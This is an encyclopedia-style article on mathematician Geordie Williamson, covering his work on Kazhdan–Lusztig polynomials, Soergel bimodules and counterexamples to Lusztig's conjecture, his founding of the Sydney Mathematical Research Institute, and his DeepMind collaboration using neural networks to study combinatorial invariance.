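# Geordie Williamson: from representation theory to AI-assisted mathematics

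## Who is Geordie Williamson, and what does a representation theorist study?

Geordie Williamson (born 1981) is an Australian mathematician who works in representation theory, the study of symmetry through matrices. He is a professor at the University of Sydney and the founding director of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute. In the 2010s he proved some long-standing conjectures and found counterexamples to others, and in 2018 the Royal Society elected him a fellow at the age of 36. In 2020 he became a consultant to the AI company DeepMind, and with its researchers he made some of the first uses of neural networks in pure mathematics. The Simons Foundation, an American research funder, goes further in its short biography *Geordie Williamson*, saying that he "pioneered" their use on hard mathematical problems. Many mathematicians now work with AI, but Williamson started early and was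 already established in a very abstract field, so his career shows unusually clearly what the new tools added to the old methods.

### Education and posts

Williamson began a Bachelor of Arts at the University of Sydney in 2000. At first he preferred English to mathematics, which he thought was "just bookkeeping", as he recalled in a 2018 profile in Port News. A second-year course on Galois theory changed his mind. Évariste Galois showed around 1830 that whether an equation can be solved by a formula depends on the symmetries among its roots, so the course already involved groups. Williamson told the journalist David Myton that a lecture contained an idea he "could never have come up with" himself.

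He stayed for an honours year, the research year that Australian students can add to a first degree, and finished in 2003 with first-class honours and the University Medal. *An introduction to the symmetric group algebra* (2025) lists his honours thesis, whose title begins *Mind your P and Q-symbols*, in its bibliography. The thesis is about the Kazhdan–Lusztig basis of an algebra closely related to the symmetric groups. About seventeen years later, DeepMind's models learned to predict the polynomials associated with that basis.

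Williamson did a doctorate at Freiburg, in south-west Germany, from 2004 to 2008. The supervisor, Wolfgang Soergel, switched to German for their first mathematical conversation and left the new student to catch up. The thesis, *Singular Soergel bimodules*, extended a class of algebraic objects that Soergel had introduced to study Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials by algebra alone. From 2008 to 2011 Williamson was at Oxford, with a postdoctoral position under Raphaël Rouquier, according to the University of Sydney's *Professor Geordie Williamson*, and a Junior Research Fellowship at St Peter's College. According to Williamson's online CV, the next positions were Advanced Researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn from 2011 to 2016 and professor at Sydney from 2017.

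Computers were part of this work well before neural networks were. In the 2018 interview with Myton, Williamson estimated that he spent about 30 per cent of his time with pen and paper and about 40 per cent talking or calculating with other people. He spent the rest writing code and running tests on supercomputers in Sydney and Bonn.

After returning to Australia, Williamson was Distinguished Visiting Professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 2020/21 and led its special year on geometric and modular representation theory. Most of the special year moved online because of the pandemic, according to his homepage, *Geordie Williamson*. The Institute's *Workshop on Representation Theory and Geometry* lists 18 speakers, including Rouquier and George Lusztig, for the virtual meeting he organised in March 2021.

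He also sat on Australia's National Science and Technology Council, the government's top science advisory body, which the prime minister chairs. His CV gives the dates as 2018–2021, while the Department of Industry's *Portfolio appointments and vacancies* lists his formal term as 1 January 2019 to 31 December 2021. Since 2021 he has been an editor of *Inventiones mathematicae*, one of the most selective journals in mathematics, where Kazhdan and Lusztig published their polynomials in 1979.

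### The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute

Australia trains good mathematicians but tends to lose them. In the Port News profile, Anthony Henderson, another representation theorist at Sydney, said that most top institutions abroad had an Australian mathematician, while at home "we haven't had the institutions here to lure them back". In May 2018 the university announced that Williamson and Henderson would direct a new research institute. The Simon Marais Foundation gave 5 million Australian dollars, and the University of Sydney's *New research institute to transform mathematics in Australia* (2018) promised visitors long residencies without the usual teaching and administration. Drawing on his time in Bonn, where his job was only research, Williamson said in the same piece, "It means you back yourself to try harder problems".

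According to the University of Sydney (2018), the sum had grown to a ten-year total of 6.5 million dollars by the launch on 12 November 2018, and the other donors included the Hooper Shaw Foundation. In *The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute*, Henderson (2019) credits Jacqui Ramagge, then head of the School of Mathematics and Statistics, with leading the fundraising drive, which took less than a year.

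The model for the Sydney institute was Bonn. In Times Higher Education's *Sydney maths institute aims to lure back native talent* (2018), Williamson describes how Friedrich Hirzebruch left Princeton for Germany in the 1950s, when Bonn was "a complete backwater", and over 50 years built one of the world's leading centres there. Hirzebruch's move had looked like "intellectual suicide", and Williamson told Port News that people saw his own decision to stay in Sydney as a milder version of it. He thought salaries would not solve the problem of attracting leading mathematicians, because they will not move to a place without people to talk to.

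This is why the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute runs a visitor programme, which Henderson called its core function. Applicants from abroad proposed to spend at least a month in Australia, including at least two weeks in Sydney, and could spend the rest at other Australian universities. The first round brought in 19 people from eight countries, with hosts at 11 universities, and nearly all planned to stay for one to three months. The institute's *2024 end-of-year message* (2024) reports 57 visitors from 17 countries in a single year, for a combined 319 weeks, or an average of between five and six weeks each. That is a long research visit, though rather shorter than the residencies of up to a year that Port News had described.

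The University of Sydney's *$55.1 million to position Australia as world leader in maths* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the institute had hosted more than 220 international visitors, run more than 85 events and, since 2022, contributed to over 100 papers. It also announces new gifts of 28.7 million dollars from the two founding donors and 26.4 million from the university. The activity figures don't include how many mathematicians have moved back to Australia. Bringing them back was the ambition in 2018 and, judging by the Bonn precedent, would take decades.

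Henderson left in 2022. The topologist Stephan Tillmann is now executive director, and Milena Radnović and Tiangang Cui became deputy directors in April 2026.

The institute's work has followed its director's interests towards AI. In the 2026 announcement, Williamson named the use of AI on very hard mathematical problems as a particular focus of the institute's basic research. The institute has also looked at how mathematics can help people understand AI. In November and December 2025 it ran a six-week programme that Williamson organised with Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* explains that nobody understands very well what neural networks do or how they learn, and that many mathematicians would like to help but lack a clear way to start. Speakers included Chris Olah, who leads the interpretability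 team at the AI company Anthropic, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

### Groups and representations

A group is a system of symmetries, meaning a collection of moves that one can carry out one after another and undo. The running example here is the symmetric group $S_3$, which consists of the six ways of rearranging three objects. Written as strings, they are 123 (which leaves everything in place), 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives a rearrangement on this list. In general, $S_n$ contains all $n! = 1 \times 2 \times \cdots \times n$ rearrangements, or permutations, of $n$ objects.

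A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that combining two symmetries corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Matrices are much easier to calculate with than abstract symmetries. For $S_3$, a natural choice is the $3 \times 3$ matrices that shuffle the coordinates of a point $(a, b, c)$. Shuffling equal coordinates changes nothing, so these matrices fix every point on the line through the origin and $(1,1,1)$. They also keep every point of the plane $a + b + c = 0$ in that plane, where they act as the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle. The three-dimensional representation therefore splits into a line and a plane, neither of which contains a smaller representation.

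Pieces with nothing smaller inside them are called irreducible. For a given group, a representation theorist wants a full list of these pieces, with the dimension and character of each. The character is the function that gives, for every element of the group, the sum of the diagonal entries of its matrix. For the coordinate shuffles, this sum is the number of objects that stay in place, so it is 3 for the identity, 1 for a swap of two objects and 0 for a rotation of all three.

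The answer depends on what kind of numbers go into the matrices. Suppose that 3 counts as zero, which is called working in characteristic 3. The coordinates of $(1,1,1)$ now add up to zero, so the line lies inside the plane $a+b+c=0$, and the splitting fails. Similar failures occur in characteristic $p$ for any prime $p$ that divides the number of elements in the group. Representations over such number systems are called modular, and they are Williamson's speciality. In an interview with Laura Watson, *Geordie Williamson talks maths, poetry and launching SMRI*, he explained that the classical theory "breaks down" here, and that for about a century a few people had suspected a deeper theory underneath. It is easy to ask for the dimensions and characters of these representations, but the known approaches use some of the most advanced tools in algebraic geometry.

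### From permutations to Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

Much of that machinery depends on a family of polynomials, which for the symmetric groups are indexed by pairs of permutations.

An inversion in a permutation is a pair of entries in the wrong order, the larger before the smaller. The length of a permutation $x$ is its number of inversions:

$$\ell(x) = \#\{\, i < j : x(i) > x(j) \,\}.$$

So 132 has length 1 (only the 3 and the 2 are out of order), while 321 has length 3. The length is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring entries needed to turn 123 into the permutation.

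The Bruhat graph has a point for each permutation. A line joins two of them when one becomes the other by swapping any two entries, neighbours or not, and an arrow on the line leads to the permutation with more inversions. For $S_3$ this gives nine arrows:

| Permutation | Length | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | 0 | 132, 213, 321 |
| 132 | 1 | 231, 312 |
| 213 | 1 | 231, 312 |
| 231 | 2 | 321 |
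| 312 | 2 | 321 |
| 321 | 3 | (none) |

In the Bruhat order, $x \le y$ if some route along the arrows leads from $x$ to $y$, or if the two are equal. The Bruhat interval $[x, y]$ consists of all the permutations on routes from $x$ to $y$, with the arrows that join them. For instance, the interval from 132 to 321 contains 132, 231, 312 and 321, and its four arrows form a square. The interval from 123 to 321 is the whole graph.

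All this makes sense for any Coxeter group, meaning a group that reflections generate, and the symmetric groups are the simplest family. (In the triangle picture of $S_3$, each swap of two objects is a reflection.) In 1979 David Kazhdan and George Lusztig attached to every pair $x, y$ in a Coxeter group a polynomial $P_{x,y}(q)$ with whole-number coefficients. The definition is recursive, as Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2021), in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, explain (Williamson is one of the colleagues). One starts at the identity and works outwards through the group, and each step may call on any of the polynomials from earlier steps. There is no short formula to write down. Three properties are enough for small cases, though:

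- $P_{x,y}$ is zero unless $x \le y$.
- If $x \le y$, the constant term is 1.
- If $x < y$, the degree is at most $(\ell(y) - \ell(x) - 1)/2$.

In $S_3$ these determine all but one of the polynomials. Of the 36 ordered pairs, 19 satisfy $x \le y$. In 18 of those the lengths differ by 2 or less, so the polynomial can have no term in $q$ and is simply 1. The exception is the pair 123 and 321, where the difference is 3 and the bound would allow a $q$. Blundell and colleagues credit work of the early 1990s with showing that $P_{x,y} = 1$ exactly when the interval is regular, meaning that every point in it has the same number of lines (ignoring the arrowheads). The interval from 123 to 321 is the full graph of $S_3$, where every permutation has three lines, so this polynomial is 1, as it is for the other 18 pairs.

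The first polynomial other than 0 and 1 appears in $S_4$, which has 24 permutations. It is $P_{x,y} = 1 + q$, where $x = 1324$ has length 1 and $y = 3412$ has length 4. Four permutations of length 2 and four of length 3 lie between them, so the interval has ten points. The interval is not regular, because the bottom and top points have four lines each while the eight in the middle have only three.

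For a representation theorist, these polynomials matter because of their values at $q = 1$. Kazhdan and Lusztig conjectured, and two pairs of mathematicians independently proved in 1981, that the numbers $P_{x,y}(1)$ count how often each irreducible piece occurs inside certain standard representations of Lie algebras, the algebraic counterparts of continuous symmetry groups. For example, if the polynomial is $1 + q$, the piece occurs twice. These representations are infinite-dimensional and hard to take apart directly.

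Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials soon become impractical to calculate by hand, but Blundell and colleagues point out that a computer with enough memory can produce billions of them, which is useful for training a machine-learning model. Such a model could look for a link between the polynomials and the shapes of intervals in the graph. The ten-point shape from $S_4$ occurs a second time in the same graph, between 2143 and 4231, and the polynomial is again $1 + q$. In the 1980s Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that an interval's shape, without the permutation labels, always determines its polynomial. This is known as the combinatorial invariance conjecture.

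## Which results made Williamson's name, and what honours followed?

Williamson is best known for two results from 2012 and 2013. He and Ben Elias of the University of Oregon proved that Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials never have negative coefficients, as Kazhdan and Lusztig had conjectured in 1979. He then found that Lusztig's conjectured formula for modular representations, which uses the same polynomials, fails at much larger primes than specialists had expected. Both results came from studying Soergel bimodules, algebraic objects that behave much better over the real numbers than in characteristic $p$.

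### Why the coefficients ought to count something

The recursion that defines Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials involves subtraction, so a negative coefficient could turn up at any step. Kazhdan and Lusztig soon explained why this never happens for the symmetric groups and some other Coxeter groups. For these groups, each coefficient is the dimension of a vector space, and a dimension can't be negative. The vector spaces come from Schubert varieties, geometric shapes defined by polynomial equations. Each element of the group has its own Schubert variety.

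For example, the polynomial for the pair 2143 and 4231 in $S_4$ is $1+q$. Elias and Williamson (2014) work through this case in *Kazhdan-Lusztig conjectures and shadows of Hodge theory*. After dropping some directions in which nothing interesting happens, the corresponding shape is the set of all planes through the origin in $\mathbb{C}^4$ that meet a fixed plane in at least a line. This shape is smooth except at one point, the fixed plane. To remove this singularity, one records with each plane $V$ a line that lies in both $V$ and the fixed plane. There is only one such line unless $V$ is the fixed plane, in which case any line through the origin in it will do. The lines through the origin in $\mathbb{C}^2$ form a sphere, which has one cohomology class in dimension 0 (it is connected) and one in dimension 2 (it encloses a cavity). These two classes give the $1$ and the $q$.

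In general the coefficients are dimensions in intersection cohomology, a theory that Mark Goresky and Robert MacPherson invented in the 1970s for shapes with singular points. But Schubert varieties exist only for Coxeter groups that come from Lie groups or their infinite-dimensional relatives, the Kac–Moody groups. The symmetries of a regular pentagon or an icosahedron also form Coxeter groups, and these groups have no known Schubert varieties. The French survey *La théorie de Hodge des bimodules de Soergel (d'après Soergel et Elias-Williamson)* (2017) describes the general case as one of the central problems of the field since 1979.

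### Soergel bimodules

Wolfgang Soergel, Williamson's doctoral supervisor, had proposed a way to avoid using the shapes. He started from school algebra. Let $s$ be the reflection that sends $x$ to $-x$. The polynomials that $s$ leaves unchanged are the even ones, and every polynomial is an even one plus $x$ times an even one.

For any Coxeter group, let $R$ be the ring of polynomials on a space where the group acts by reflections. For a reflection $s$, Soergel's building block $B_s$ consists of sums of pairs $f \otimes g$ of polynomials in $R$, where a factor unchanged by $s$ may move across the $\otimes$ sign. One can multiply these sums by polynomials on the left and right, so $B_s$ is a bimodule. For a word in several reflections, such as $s\,t\,u$, one multiplies the corresponding blocks together. These products usually split into smaller pieces, which are the Soergel bimodules. Each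 element $x$ of the group contributes one new piece, $B_x$, which appears in the product for a shortest word for $x$ but not in the product for any shorter word.

In $S_3$, the permutation 321 is the product $s_1 s_2 s_1$ of three swaps of neighbouring entries. Setting the variables on the right-hand side to zero makes everything finite-dimensional. The product of the three corresponding blocks then has dimensions 1, 3, 3, 1 in successive degrees. It splits into the new piece, with dimensions 1, 2, 2, 1, and a shifted copy of the piece for $s_1$, with dimensions 0, 1, 1, 0.

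Soergel showed that each $B_x$ has a canonical set of layers, with one type of layer for each group element $y$. Counting the layers of type $y$ in each degree gives a polynomial. Soergel conjectured that, up to a change of variable, this is the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial $P_{y,x}$. If so, the coefficients of $P_{y,x}$ count layers and therefore cannot be negative.

Soergel proved this for the groups with Schubert varieties, but he had to go back to geometry to do it. *The Hodge theory of Soergel bimodules* (Elias and Williamson, 2012) lists the only other known cases as two families of groups for which closed formulas for the polynomials already existed.

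### Hodge theory with no shape underneath

Elias and Williamson argued by induction along the Bruhat order. They assumed that Soergel's conjecture holds for $x$ and everything below $xs$, where $xs$ is longer than $x$. The product $B_xB_s$ contains the new piece $B_{xs}$, and possibly copies of $B_y$ for shorter elements $y$. The conjecture determines how many copies of each $B_y$ must split off. The actual number for each $y$ is the rank of a bilinear form, so the step succeeds exactly when all these forms are non-degenerate, meaning that no non-zero vector pairs to zero with every vector.

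This is hard to check because each form is the restriction of a form on a larger space, and restriction can destroy non-degeneracy. For example, $x^2 - y^2$ is non-degenerate on the plane but vanishes on the line $x = y$. The form $x^2 + y^2$ is positive on every non-zero vector, which makes it definite, so it remains non-degenerate on any line. Elias and Williamson therefore set out to prove the stronger statement that the forms are definite.

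Two classical theorems give this kind of control for smooth projective varieties. Let $H$ be the cohomology, with degrees numbered symmetrically around 0, and let $\rho$ be a suitable operator that raises degree by 2.

- **Hard Lefschetz:** for every $i \ge 0$, the map $\rho^i: H^{-i} \to H^{i}$ is an isomorphism.
- **Hodge–Riemann relations:** on the vectors in $H^{-i}$ that $\rho^{i+1}$ sends to zero, the form $(a,b) = \langle a, \rho^i b\rangle$ is definite, with a sign that alternates in a known way.

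The usual proofs rely on Hodge theory, which needs an actual shape to work on. Elias and Williamson proved both statements for Soergel bimodules of every Coxeter group by algebra alone. They adapted a strategy that Mark Andrea de Cataldo and Luca Migliorini had used in geometry. Instead of the single operator $\rho$ on $B_xB_s$, they took a family

$$L_\zeta = \rho \otimes 1 + 1 \otimes \zeta\rho, \qquad \zeta \ge 0,$$

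in which the first term acts on $B_x$ and the second on $B_s$. When $\zeta$ is very large, the Hodge–Riemann relations follow from those for $B_x$. Now let $\zeta$ shrink to 0. The signs of a form can change only if it becomes degenerate along the way, and hard Lefschetz for every $\zeta$ rules that out. The signs at $\zeta = 0$ must therefore be the right ones.

Elias and Williamson still had to prove hard Lefschetz itself. A geometer would cut the variety with a hyperplane and use what is known in one dimension lower, but here there was no variety. They instead used Rouquier complexes, which are named after Williamson's former mentor at Oxford and consist of sequences of Soergel bimodules. These complexes give a map from $B_xB_s$ into simpler bimodules that is injective in negative degrees, which was enough to complete the induction.

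The pentagon shows how odd the outcome is. Its symmetry group has ten elements, and the associated ring has dimensions 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, as the cohomology of a smooth five-dimensional variety might. But the golden ratio appears in the ring's multiplication rules, where an actual flag variety would have whole numbers. Elias and Williamson check both theorems for the pentagon by hand in their 2014 survey.

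The paper appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2014. Besides proving positivity, it completed an algebraic proof of the 1981 theorem on representations of Lie algebras. *Light leaves and Lusztig's conjecture* (2013) calls the work a "revolution" that created a new subject, algebraic Hodge theory. Williamson later developed a local version of the theory, which leads to an algebraic proof of the Jantzen conjectures, as *The Hodge theory of the Hecke category* (2016) explains. These conjectures concern the finer structure of the same representations, and Alexander Beilinson and Joseph Bernstein had first proved them using geometry.

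### Lusztig's conjecture and its expected bound

In 1980 Lusztig proposed a counterpart of the Lie algebra formula for algebraic groups in characteristic $p$, such as $\mathrm{SL}_n$, the group of $n \times n$ matrices with determinant 1. In *Lectures on the Geometry and Modular Representation Theory of Algebraic Groups* (2020), Joshua Ciappara and Williamson write it as

$$[L_x] = \sum_y (-1)^{\ell(x)+\ell(y)}\, P_{w_0y,\,w_0x}(1)\,[\Delta_y].$$

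Here $L_x$ is an irreducible representation, the $\Delta_y$ are standard representations with known characters, and the brackets denote characters. The labels $x$ and $y$ come from an infinite Coxeter group, and $w_0$ is the longest element of the finite Coxeter group inside it. The coefficients do not depend on $p$, so a single calculation would cover every prime above some bound.

Several groups of mathematicians had proved the formula for all sufficiently large $p$, without saying how large. Peter Fiebig then gave an explicit bound, which for $\mathrm{SL}_{n+1}$ is at least of the order of $n^{n^2}$, a number with about a hundred digits for $\mathrm{SL}_{11}$. Specialists thought that $p > h$ was a realistic bound, where $h$ is the Coxeter number of the group, which is $n$ for $\mathrm{SL}_n$. For $\mathrm{SL}_{11}$ this would include every prime from 13 upwards. Computer calculations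 had confirmed the formula only for some small primes and groups. In 2009 Williamson and Fiebig bet on the conjecture, and Williamson's CV lists the stake, "One case of very good wine", among his major prizes, with the date March 2015.

### How a whole number breaks the formula

Soergel had shown that part of Lusztig's conjecture is equivalent to the claim that, for $p > n$, the bimodules of $S_n$ split in characteristic $p$ as they do in characteristic zero.

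A piece splits off a larger bimodule if there are maps from the piece into the bimodule and back whose composite is the identity. In the simplest case there is only one map each way, up to scale, and their composite is multiplication by a whole number $d$. The form is then the one-entry matrix $(d)$. Over the rational numbers, dividing by $d$ gives the identity, so the piece splits off. In characteristic $p$ this works only if $p$ does not divide $d$. If $d = 6$, the piece splits off in characteristic 5, where 6 equals 1, but not in characteristic 2 or 3, where 6 equals 0. *Parity sheaves and the Hecke category* (Williamson, 2018) gives a geometric example, the cone $x^2 = -yz$, whose form is $(-2)$, so the splitting fails only in characteristic 2.

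A few such failures were known, but only at primes small compared with the group. In 2011 Patrick Polo found failures at arbitrarily large primes, but the failure at a prime $p$ occurred only in $\mathrm{SL}_{4p}$, well outside the range $p > n$. Contradicting the expected bound requires an entry $d$ with a prime factor larger than $n$.

Williamson (2013), in *Schubert calculus and torsion explosion*, found a way to manufacture them. It uses polynomials in $x_1, \dots, x_4$ and the operators

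$$\partial_i(f) = \frac{f - s_i f}{x_i - x_{i+1}},$$

where $s_i$ swaps $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$. Symmetric polynomials without a constant term count as zero. One round of the calculation is to multiply by $x_1$, apply $\partial_1$, multiply by $x_4^2$, apply $\partial_3$ and then apply $\partial_2$. Write $a = x_1$ and $b = -x_4$. A round turns $a$ into $a + b$ and $b$ into $a$, so repeated rounds give

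$$a \;\to\; a+b \;\to\; 2a+b \;\to\; 3a+2b \;\to\; 5a+3b \;\to\; \cdots$$

The coefficients are the Fibonacci numbers $1, 1, 2, 3, 5, \dots$, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Williamson's main theorem turns any number produced in this way into a one-entry form for a larger group, up to sign. Each multiplication by $x_1$ or $x_4$ costs one extra row and column. The Fibonacci number $F_{i+1}$, which appears after $i$ rounds, therefore belongs to $\mathrm{SL}_{3i+5}$. The size of the matrices grows steadily while the entry grows exponentially:

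| Rounds $i$ | Group | $F_{i+1}$ (prime in each row) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $\mathrm{SL}_{35}$ | 89 |
| 12 | $\mathrm{SL}_{41}$ | 233 |
| 16 | $\mathrm{SL}_{53}$ | 1,597 |
| 22 | $\mathrm{SL}_{71}$ | 28,657 |
| 28 | $\mathrm{SL}_{89}$ | 514,229 |

Lusztig's formula fails for $\mathrm{SL}_{35}$ in characteristic 89 and for $\mathrm{SL}_{89}$ in characteristic 514,229. It still holds for each group once the characteristic is large enough, but the threshold is far higher than people had thought.

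The Fibonacci family was enough to show that no bound proportional to $n$ can work. It did not settle the true rate of growth, because mathematicians had only conjectured that infinitely many Fibonacci numbers are prime. In an appendix, Alex Kontorovich, Peter McNamara and Williamson allowed more varied products of two simple matrices,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

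and applied recent number theory by Jean Bourgain and Kontorovich. For every large $L$, some product of at most $L$ of these matrices has a prime entry greater than a constant times $1.101^L$, and this prime causes a failure in $\mathrm{SL}_{3L+5}$. The bad primes thus grow at least exponentially with $n$, which rules out any polynomial bound as well. Williamson's *On torsion in the intersection cohomology of Schubert varieties* (2015) extends the conclusion to the other infinite families of simple groups.

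### James's conjecture

The same examples disproved a conjecture about symmetric groups that Gordon James made in 1990. An irreducible representation of $S_r$ in characteristic zero usually breaks up when reduced modulo $p$, and the decomposition numbers are the number of times each modular irreducible appears. James conjectured, in effect, that for $p > \sqrt{r}$ one could calculate these numbers from a related algebra over the complex numbers, where formulas of Kazhdan–Lusztig type apply.

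Williamson showed that a bad prime $p$ for $\mathrm{SL}_N$ gives a counterexample to James's conjecture in $S_r$, with $r = p\,N(N-1)/2$, whenever $p$ is greater than $N(N-1)/2$. In the table, 89 and 233 are too small, but 1,597 is greater than $53 \times 52/2 = 1{,}378$, so the conjecture fails for $r = 1{,}597 \times 1{,}378 = 2{,}200{,}666$. Random computer searches with five variables instead of four found a slightly smaller counterexample, with $p = 2{,}237$, $N = 40$ and $r = 1{,}744{,}860$. These examples are too large for anyone to have found by working through the symmetric groups in order. Williamson called their enormous size a relic of the method, and left open what the smallest counterexample is.

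### What replaced the old formulas

The underlying problem is that the decomposition theorem, the geometric result that makes Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials so useful, can fail in characteristic $p$. Daniel Juteau, Carl Mautner and Williamson had already suggested studying the pieces that do appear when it fails, which they named parity sheaves. On each stratum of the variety, their cohomology lies only in even degrees or only in odd ones. Their characters form the $p$-canonical basis, a version of the Kazhdan–Lusztig basis that depends on $p$. Its polynomials also have non-negative coefficients. For a fixed element, they agree with the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials once $p is large enough, and for symmetric groups up to $S_7$ they agree for every $p$.

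In *Tilting modules and the p-canonical basis* (2015), Simon Riche and Williamson proved that the geometric description of these objects matches a description by diagrams, generators and relations. Further work with Pramod Achar and Shotaro Makisumi led to new character formulas. According to Watson, Williamson and collaborators found a replacement for Lusztig's formula in characteristic $p$, and proved a corrected version of it when $p$ is at least $2h-2$.

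The new answers are harder to use than Lusztig's formula, which was attractive because one could compute it without worrying about the prime. The counterexamples showed that the prime can't always be ignored. There is an algorithm for the $p$-canonical basis, but no uniform description for the infinite groups that matter most, and Williamson called this one of the most interesting problems in representation theory.

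### Honours, 2016–2019

Williamson won four international prizes in 2016. According to his CV, he received the Chevalley Prize of the American Mathematical Society in January, a European Mathematical Society Prize in July, a Clay Research Award in September and the 2017 New Horizons in Mathematics Prize in December. The Royal Society's *Professor Geordie Williamson FRS* credits all four to the positivity proof, the algebraic proof of the Jantzen conjectures and the counterexamples to the expected bounds, which it says "came as a shock to a whole community of researchers". Williamson shared the New Horizons Prize, worth 100,000 US dollars, with Elias, his co-author on the positivity proof. His lecture for the European prize was about the Hodge theory behind that proof.

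In 2018 both the Royal Society and the Australian Academy of Science elected him a fellow. He was then the youngest living Fellow of the Royal Society. The Australian Academy of Science's *Professor Geordie Williamson FAA FRS* lists the same achievements and names James's conjecture.

That August he gave a plenary lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Rio de Janeiro, the first by a mathematician working in Australia. He spoke on parity sheaves and the Hecke category, the setting for Soergel bimodules and their characteristic-$p$ versions, and dedicated the accompanying paper to Soergel.

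The Australian Mathematical Society awarded him its medal in December 2018. Watson's article on the award puts the counterexamples and the new character formula first. The Australian Academy of Science awarded him the Christopher Heyde Medal in May 2019.

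## How did Williamson come to work with DeepMind, and what did they find?

Williamson and researchers at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, then studied the trained network for clues about where the polynomials come from. This led them to find and prove a new formula for the polynomials of symmetric groups. They also conjectured a more general version, which would imply the combinatorial invariance conjecture for those groups. They published the work in late 2021. An OpenAI model proved the full conjecture in October 2026.

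### From the Royal Society to DeepMind

Williamson met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, in 2018, when the Royal Society admitted them both as fellows. Williamson called their talk "one of the most inspiring conversations of my life" (quoted in Thomas 2026, *Enter the centaur*). They began working together in 2020, and Williamson's CV lists a consultancy with DeepMind from that year to the present.

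Williamson had loved computers as a child and had long written code for his research. But he told a workshop in 2026 that he had been surprised for 20 years by "how unhelpful computers were for me as a working mathematician". One difficulty was that the matrices in his work are often too large even for a computer. Another, at least with Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, was that even a very long list of examples didn't show why they come out as they do.

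### The conjecture before 2021

The first joint project was on the combinatorial invariance conjecture. Written $[x,y] \cong [x',y']$, two Bruhat intervals have the same shape if one can match up their elements so that the order is the same in both. In symbols, the conjecture is that

$$[x,y] \cong [x',y'] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_{x,y} = P_{x',y'},$$

even if the two intervals lie in different Coxeter groups. It is not obvious why this should be true. The recursion for $P_{x,y}$ makes constant use of the group, for example by multiplying elements by a chosen reflection, and none of that information is visible in the bare order. (The arrows of the Bruhat graph are visible. Dyer proved in 1991 that the order of an interval determines them, so one may use the order or the graph.)

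Most of the early progress was on lower intervals, which start at the identity. Delanoy proved the conjecture for these intervals in simply-laced Coxeter groups, which include the symmetric groups, in *Invariance Combinatoire des Polynomes de Kazhdan-Lusztig sur les intervalles partant de l'origine* (2003). In 2006 Francesco Brenti, Fabrizio Caselli and Mario Marietti extended the result to lower intervals in every Coxeter group.

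They used special matchings. A special matching pairs each element of an interval with one directly above or below it, in a way that respects the order. In $S_3$, for instance, swapping the first two entries pairs 123 with 213, 132 with 312 and 231 with 321. The usual recursion relies on pairings like this one, and one can still recognise a special matching after erasing the labels. Every lower interval except the single point has at least one special matching. But Caselli and Marietti (2026), in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*, point out that other intervals may have none, so the method cannot cover all intervals.

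In May 2021 Gastón Burrull, Nicolás Libedinsky and David Plaza proved the conjecture for $\widetilde{A}_2$, the group generated by reflections in the lines of a tiling of the plane by equilateral triangles. According to *Combinatorial invariance conjecture for $\widetilde{A}_2$* (2021), this was the first proof for an infinite group with non-trivial Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. For general intervals in the symmetric groups, mathematicians still had no good idea how to compute the polynomial from the graph.

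### Training a network and looking inside it

Williamson (2026), in *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?*, shows the difficulty with a slide of eight Bruhat graphs, each next to its polynomial, such as $1+2q$, $1+3q$, $1+q+2q^2$ or $1+2q^2+q^3$. If the conjecture is true, something in each picture accounts for the coefficients of its polynomial, but the pictures are tangles of lines and it is hard to know where to look.

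The team first assembled a large set of intervals with known polynomials. They removed the permutation labels and trained a graph neural network to predict the polynomial from the graph. The network keeps a list of numbers at every point. In each round, it updates each point's list using the lists of neighbouring points, so information spreads along the lines. After a few rounds, it combines all the lists into a prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its predictions closer to the known polynomials.

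Williamson called the network "extraordinarily successful", and his institute, SMRI, described the results as "impressively accurate". According to the team's paper in *Nature*, *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), the network's predictions became much more accurate when it received only a part of the graph that earlier research had suggested might be enough.

This was already evidence for the conjecture, because a network can't predict well from a graph that lacks the necessary information. But it was not an explanation, because a trained network is a very long formula with no obvious meaning, and it may also be wrong on intervals it wasn't trained on.

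The next step was saliency analysis, which calculates how much the prediction for a given interval would change if a particular edge counted slightly more or less. This is a gradient, and programs already compute gradients to train the network. Some edges affected the prediction far more than others.

The team then used the labels, which the network had never received, to see which swaps the important edges represented. Swaps involving the first or last of the $n$ objects came up more often than expected, and swaps of neighbours less often. It was not clear at first why, since the recursion gives neighbouring swaps a special role.

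Williamson says it took about two weeks to train the network, then two months to inspect the gradients and seven months to arrive at the new formula. By those figures, the mathematicians spent roughly three-quarters of the project working out what the clue meant.

### Hypercubes: a theorem and a conjecture

What they found was a way to divide an interval $[x,y]$ in $S_n$. Take all the permutations in it that have the largest entry, $n$, in the same position as $x$ does. If one deletes the $n$ from each of them, they form an interval in the smaller group $S_{n-1}$. Every arrow that leads out of this set swaps $n$ with another entry, and groups of these arrows span hypercubes. (A square is a two-dimensional hypercube and an ordinary cube a three-dimensional one.)

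The interval from 123 to 321 is a small example. The permutations that end in 3 are 123 and 213, which become 12 and 21, the two elements of $S_2$. Two arrows lead from 213 out of this set, one to 231 and the other to 312. From each of those an arrow leads on to 321, which completes a square:

$$213 \to 231 \to 321, \qquad 213 \to 312 \to 321.$$

Blundell and colleagues proved a formula, valid for all symmetric groups, that computes the polynomial from the smaller interval and the hypercubes. The formula does not prove combinatorial invariance, because identifying the permutations with $n$ in the right position requires the labels. Two intervals with the same shape might divide differently, and the theorem does not guarantee that their polynomials agree.

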